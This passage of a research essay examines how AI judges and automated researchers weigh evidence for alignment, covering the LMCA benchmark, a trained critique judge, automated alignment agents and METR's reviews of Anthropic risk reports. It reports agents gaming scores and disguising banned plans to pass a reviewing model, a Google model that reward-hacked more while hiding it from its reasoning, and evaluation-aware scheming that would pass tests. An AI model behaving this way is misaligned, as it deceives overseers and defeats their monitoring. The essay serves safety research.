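The labels in TASTE therefore show what some experienced researchers clearly prefer. A model that predicted these labels well could replace some of the feedback researchers give each other. But nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels can't show which would have produced better research. The filtering also removed most of the close calls, where advice might be most useful. The remaining 92 labels came from only six researchers, one of whom supplied 38.

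### Rating critiques of arguments

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is the dataset of rated arguments that Cooper and colleagues first described in 2025. It now contains 560 texts that defend a position and 1,461 critiques of them. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, three of which matter most here. Centrality is how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true. Then

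extent to which the critique refutes the position = centrality × strength

The overall rating starts from this product, and raters adjust it for insight, clarity and errors.

A critique can be entirely correct and still barely weaken a position. Suppose someone argues that a company should not release a model just because it passed honesty tests, since the model may behave honestly only when it recognises a test. They mention in passing that all the tests were in English, and a critic correctly points out that a fifth of them were in French. The critique scores 1 for correctness and 1 for strength, because it completely refutes the claim it attacks. But its centrality is perhaps 0.05, so it refutes only a twentieth of the position, and someone who had fully accepted the position should still believe it with a probability of about 0.95.

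A model judge that rated this critique 0.9 because it is accurate and concerns honesty tests would be making much the same mistake as one that overclaims a result's relevance. Both would treat something true and on topic as changing a conclusion that it barely affects. A critique with a centrality of 0 corresponds to a result with a Bayes factor of 1.

Models also misjudge how strong a critique is. One position in LMCA is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But the premise only reports a belief, so it makes no moral claim. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings between 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9. The model seems to have treated the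 word's presence as proof of the objection, which is the kind of error the shortcut view predicts.

LMCA can't show which of these mistakes is more common. Cooper and colleagues found that raters often could not tell whether a critique made a weak attack on a central claim or a successful attack on a minor one, because critiques rarely state exactly what they are attacking. Cooper and colleagues therefore don't score models on centrality or strength separately. A model could score high on LMCA and still have some tendency to treat minor objections as major ones.

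Raters could settle most other disagreements by discussion. On the set that several people rated, nearly all large differences shrank to at most 0.3, even on one critique whose conclusion some raters accepted and others rejected. Three differences remained large, including one over a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Four raters gave this critique overall ratings from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because they disagreed about whether the position already accounted for this drawback.

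### Current scores

The research organisation Epoch AI explains that an LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling of 85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. The score measures whether a model gives higher ratings to better critiques. Rating every critique 0.2 too high wouldn't lower it, so it resembles a measure of discrimination more than one of calibration.

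The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026, combines LMCA, weighted at 60 per cent, with two other benchmarks. ACCoRD, weighted at 20 per cent, measures whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for example whether it considers A at least as probable as A and B together. DTBench, which makes up the remaining 20 per cent, is a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Fable 5 answers 98 per cent of them correctly.

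Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score in August 2026, at 73.6 out of an estimated maximum of about 91. Perfect scores on the other two benchmarks would have contributed 40 points, so it must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. Scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that the best models will begin to approach LMCA's ceiling around August 2027.

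### Training a judge on expert ratings

In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the small model Qwen 3.6-27B rates each LMCA critique with a digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. The final rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so 60 per cent on 2 and 40 per cent on 3 gives 2.4. Training adjusted a small set of added weights so that the probabilities clustered around the expert's rating. Rewarding only a correct average would have let the model produce a middling rating by splitting its probability between very high and very low digits.

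The researchers tested the judge by having it rank critiques it had not seen, comparing only critiques of the same position. A correct ranking received no penalty. The penalty for reversing two critiques was the difference between the expert's ratings, so reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 gave a penalty of 0.7. Training improved Qwen's rankings on all five divisions of the data into training and test sets, closing about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, which could reason in writing. More training might have closed more of the gap. On one division, the average penalty fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after the standard three passes through the data, and to 0.053 after twelve.

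Most of the improvement came from critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The table shows how Qwen rated those critiques on one test set.

| Author of the weak critique | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or higher before (%) | Rated 0.9 or higher after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 58 | 0.72 | 29 | 0 |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10 | 0 |

Before training, Qwen was nearly three times as likely to give a worthless critique a very high rating if a model had written it. It may have treated fluent, confident prose as a sign of quality. But part of the difference could come from how Cooper and colleagues built the dataset, since they used model judges to help select the model-written critiques and deliberately included some that those judges had overrated. Style also wasn't the whole problem, because Qwen's average rating for the weak human critiques was much too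 high as well.

The researchers want to use such a judge to reward other models when training them to reason, but they expect those models to find and exploit its weaknesses. Others object to the training itself. In the LessWrong post *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that their weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of why they don't scheme. Supporters acknowledge the risk but expect the benefit to safety research to outweigh it.

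### Why critiques may be easier to judge than proposals

The two scores can't be compared directly, because one is a correlation with expert ratings and the other is a percentage of correct choices. Still, the best models are clearly much better than guessing on LMCA, and TASTE gives little evidence that they are on proposals. There are several plausible reasons for this difference.

LMCA's texts contain most of what a judge needs. For example, a reader can work out that Aunt Dahlia's beliefs don't supply the missing "ought" without knowing anything else about her. A judge of proposals also has to predict how an experiment will turn out, know what others have already tried and decide how much the answer would matter. Researchers often disagree about these things.

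The proposals were also more alike than the critiques in LMCA. Researchers saw only the proposal that Opus 4.6 had graded highest in each batch of four, which probably removed many of the differences that a model can detect. Nearly three quarters of the researchers' scores were 2 or 3. LMCA includes both worthless critiques and devastating ones, and differences in writing style can help a model tell them apart. Its labels come mostly from one person with a detailed rubric, which makes them more consistent and so easier to predict.

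Researchers could test some of these explanations by having people write good and bad proposals in the same style, without using a model to filter them, and giving each judge a summary of earlier work. If models then matched the researchers' preferences much better, their poor results on TASTE would be due more to how the proposals were selected and to missing information than to poor judgement.

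### What a test of bearing would contain

Neither TASTE nor LMCA tests whether models can tell how an experimental result bears on a theory. The proposals in TASTE have no results yet, and the critiques in LMCA are mostly arguments. A model could therefore do well on both benchmarks and still treat an irrelevant experiment as evidence.

A direct test would give models a theoretical claim, the assumptions that connect it to experiments, and several results of different kinds. For the team with the failing benchmarks, the claim might be that a new defence will stop most prompt injections in ordinary use. The results and figures in the table are invented.

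| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Weight (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defence blocks 95 per cent of the attacks its developers used to build it | 0.9 | 0.75 | +0.8 |
| It blocks only 40 per cent of attacks that outsiders wrote later | 0.05 | 0.6 | −10.8 |
| It blocks 90 per cent of new attacks, all of them in emails | 0.6 | 0.2 | +4.8 |
| Models without the defence follow hidden instructions more often in long documents | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

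The first result is weak evidence because a defence that had only learned to recognise old attacks would probably achieve it too. The third supports a narrower claim about emails more strongly than it supports the claim about ordinary use. The fourth concerns prompt injection but has no bearing on whether this defence works. A model that reported support in all four cases would make a direction error on the second and overstate the relevance of the fourth.

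The test would also need altered copies of each result, with the direction reversed or the decisive measurement removed, so that a model could not score well by recognising the topic. Experts would estimate the two probabilities separately, before and after discussion. Researchers should keep the items on which experts still disagree and record the range of their estimates, because discarding them, as TASTE does, would leave out many of the judgements that alignment researchers have to make.

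Some of the claims should be ones that later events will settle. After the team has used the defence for several months, its records of successful attacks could show whether the claim was true and whether the experts or the models had interpreted the earlier results more accurately.

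## From experimental results to a judgement that an AI system is safe

AI agents can already do useful alignment research when benchmarks measure what the agents are trying to improve. Judging whether a system is safe is harder, because researchers also have to decide how those measurements bear on behaviour they can't safely observe.

### Automated researchers and measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for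 about 30 minutes and sent the result to a separate evaluator. It then posted the score for the other agents to build on. Agents were not allowed to use benchmark questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

The evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another scores 0.4, while one that closes half the gap on both scores 0.5. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

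The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures. On an extra benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model every time, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that probes a model for bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But the failures did not disappear. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. Improvements also did not generalise when agents worked on only one benchmark.

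Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' winning score on each failure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high.

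A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 recorded attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan to get it past a reviewing model. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. The count includes only what the monitor caught, so the true number may be higher. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

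People chose in advance which benchmarks would measure each failure, so the agents never had to judge how a score bears on alignment. The results strongly support the claim that these methods reduce the kinds of deception tested in these models. They give less support to the claim that the trained models won't deceive people in ordinary use, partly because Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks. Similar scores from a much more capable system would be weak evidence about whether it is scheming, because a schemer that recognised the tests would also pass them.

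One smaller experiment was closer to how a developer might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, which needed only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent. But the agent was trying to raise the model's Petri score, whereas Petri was an independent check in the main experiment, so the 65 per cent is weaker evidence about how the model behaves outside the audit.

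### When a proxy improves and behaviour gets worse

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a good grade without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

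During the run, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The 61 per cent fall supports the claim that the model wrote less about hacking. It is very weak evidence that the model hacked less, because the penalty would probably have reduced the writing either way. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of such a fall is 0.9 if the model is hacking less. If hacking has not declined, the probability might be only 0.1 when training does not discourage writing about hacks, which gives a Bayes factor of 9, or 9.5 decibans. It might be 0.8 when training penalises such writing, which gives a factor of about 1.1, or 0.5 decibans.

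A research assistant that saw only the 61 per cent figure and reported that reward hacking had fallen would overstate the figure's relevance. The signs in the solutions suggest that hacking increased. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first run.

The rise in unmentioned hacks also matters to developers who monitor models by reading their reasoning. A monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned, and no others, would have missed 11 per cent of hacks at the start of the run and 36 per cent at the end. If the total number of hacks grew by 26 per cent, as the signs in the solutions suggest, the number it missed would have roughly quadrupled. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

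### Ten results that share a flaw

Before releasing a system, a developer has to combine many such results into what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. The assessment might be a long risk report or one person's judgement. They argue that it can be badly wrong even if every study in it is correct within its stated uncertainty, because the uncertainties may be related. In their example, ten papers each give evidence that a new system is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten can be misleading at once.

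Suppose that a system passes ten tests, and that each pass has a probability of 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.4 if it is not. Each pass then has a Bayes factor of 2. If the passes are independent, their combined Bayes factor is 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024, which would raise a reader's probability that the system is safe from 0.5 to 0.999.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests share a flaw that gives an unsafe system the same 0.8 chance of passing each one. For a safe system, the probability of ten passes does not change. For an unsafe one, it becomes 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰, which is about a hundred times as high as before. For n passes,

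Bayes factor = 1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ 2ⁿ + 0.1)

| Passes | Factor if independent | Factor with a 10% chance of a shared flaw | New probability with the possible flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.8 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.9 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10.0 | 0.91 |

Passing more tests of the same kind can never raise the factor above 10, because if one test is flawed, they all are. If each test instead had an independent 10 per cent chance of being flawed, ten passes would give a factor of about 395.

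After ten passes, passing an equally strong test that could not have the flaw would raise the probability from 0.91 to 0.95, while passing another test that might share the flaw would add almost nothing. Checking for the flaw directly would be even more useful, because ruling it out would raise the probability to 0.999 and confirming it would return the probability to 0.5.

A realistic candidate for such a flaw is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken the evidence that the model was aligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. If a model behaves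 well only when it recognises a test, more tests that it recognises won't reveal the problem.

Other connections are harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are. For example, if one person records a coin toss, another records a second toss and a third records whether the two matched, any two records are independent of each other, but together they determine the remaining one. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training to protect its goals, every study based on the assumption that it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

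An agent could select a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but the assessment would then also depend on the agent's judgement of which papers bear on the claim.

### Why automation could make the problem worse

Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes that reviewers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in automated research to be harder to spot, partly because training on human approval does not remove the errors that people overlook.

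Copies of one model add further correlations because they share weights and training data. Agents trained against the same reward model, which scores answers during training, can also inherit its biases. If agents also design the metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect every later study that tries to improve scores on it.

Errors could then pass from one generation of AI to the next. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation helps to show that its successor is safe, so a mistaken assessment could allow a scheming system to help assess the next one. If each of ten assessments had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one was wrong.

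### Agreeing about risk for different reasons

Experts can agree that a system is low-risk and still disagree about which evidence supports that conclusion. Anthropic's August report argues from several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably mitigate some kinds of harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards.

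The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so other evidence might have changed their view. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did not redact anything.

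The difference in reasons matters for predicting the risk from later models. Suppose two reviewers estimate the risk from a system by multiplying three probabilities.

| Estimate | Reviewer who trusts the alignment evidence | Reviewer who relies on limited capability |
|---|---|---|
| The system could cause a catastrophe if it tried | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| It would try, if it could | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Safeguards would fail to stop it | 0.2 | 0.5 |
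| Overall risk | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Overall risk if a successor certainly had the capability | 0.002 | 0.1 |

The experts agree exactly about the current system, but their estimates for a fully capable successor differ by a factor of 50. A record of only their verdicts would omit this difference. A model judge that matched the experts' overall estimate could likewise have relied on the wrong evidence, and its mistake might appear only when capabilities improved.

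METR's other reviews found similar gaps between evidence and conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research and development. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

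METR had much more access for the November work, but the evidence was still hard to interpret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers can't judge its bearing.

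### Replies to the argument

Chen and colleagues offer a partial reply to Bowkis and colleagues. Many alignment failures already have benchmarks, and agents can make progress on these without anyone having to trust their judgement about alignment. This could free people to work on harder questions. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities if the remaining failures appear only during tasks that take days.

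How serious shared flaws are depends on how likely they are. If the chance of a flaw in the invented case were 0.1 per cent instead of 10, ten passes would have a factor of about 506 and the reader would end at a probability of 0.998. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to take shared flaws seriously but don't estimate how common they are. Researchers could begin to estimate this by counting how often a single assumption was responsible when later work overturned a group of studies.

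Human experts are also a weak standard for comparison, as METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's evidence suggests. Models may make the same errors as each other more often than people in a varied group do, but their errors are easier to study. Researchers can give a model thousands of versions of the same evidence and measure how its conclusions change, which would be impractical with a safety committee. They still need correct answers to compare those conclusions with.

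Bowkis and colleagues grant that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. Researchers can test their methods while this remains true. That may not be for long, because Google's accidental penalty is a warning that training can make a model's reasoning less revealing.

### Changes to research practice

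Researchers can state what each possible result would show before they run an experiment. Chen and colleagues' agents had to write a short paper describing each method before seeing its score, and could not change the paper afterwards. This prevented agents from inventing a rationale to fit the outcome, but the papers did not cover what a given score would imply about alignment. A fuller record would include estimates of how probable each outcome is if the claim is true and if it is false. Estimating the chance that Google's model would mention hacking less while continuing to hack would have required researchers to consider the effect of the penalty.

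The record should also list the assumptions that each result shares with others. In the ten-test case, knowing about the possible flaw matters much more than knowing whether a single pass has a factor of 2 or 3. The estimates will often be rough, but they can still distinguish a factor of 9 from a factor of 1.1.

Before developers let a model draft a safety assessment, they should also test it on altered evidence, as in the experiments with altered biology data. They could give it the ten-test case with the probabilities stated, then add a note that investigators had confirmed the shared flaw or ruled it out. The correct answers are 0.91 without a note, 0.5 if the flaw is confirmed and 0.999 if it is ruled out. A model that answers 0.999 every time is ignoring the correlation. Real evidence has no exact answer, but a model's estimate should still fall when a result it calls decisive is removed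 or reversed. Bowkis and colleagues propose a related test in which agents predict correlated events.

For now, people should keep responsibility for inferences from proxies, including deciding whether a benchmark measures deception, how far a result from a small model applies to a large one, and which assumptions several studies share. Models can run the experiments and look for objections. This division of work fits the results on TASTE and LMCA, where the best models rated critiques fairly well but showed little sign that they could predict which research proposals experts preferred.

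Human control is not enough if people's judgement is flawed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest interfaces that make agents point out the important decisions in their work, and structured methods for combining expert opinions. They also propose an exercise in which some agents hide errors in a collection of papers and reviewers, helped by other agents, try to find them. This would measure how many errors reviewers miss, although deliberately hidden errors may differ from those that agents make by accident.

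Reviewers should also estimate each step of a safety argument separately before they discuss the overall risk. If METR and Anthropic both did this, readers could see how much of their agreement depended on the model's limited capabilities, and which estimates to revise when a more capable model arrived.
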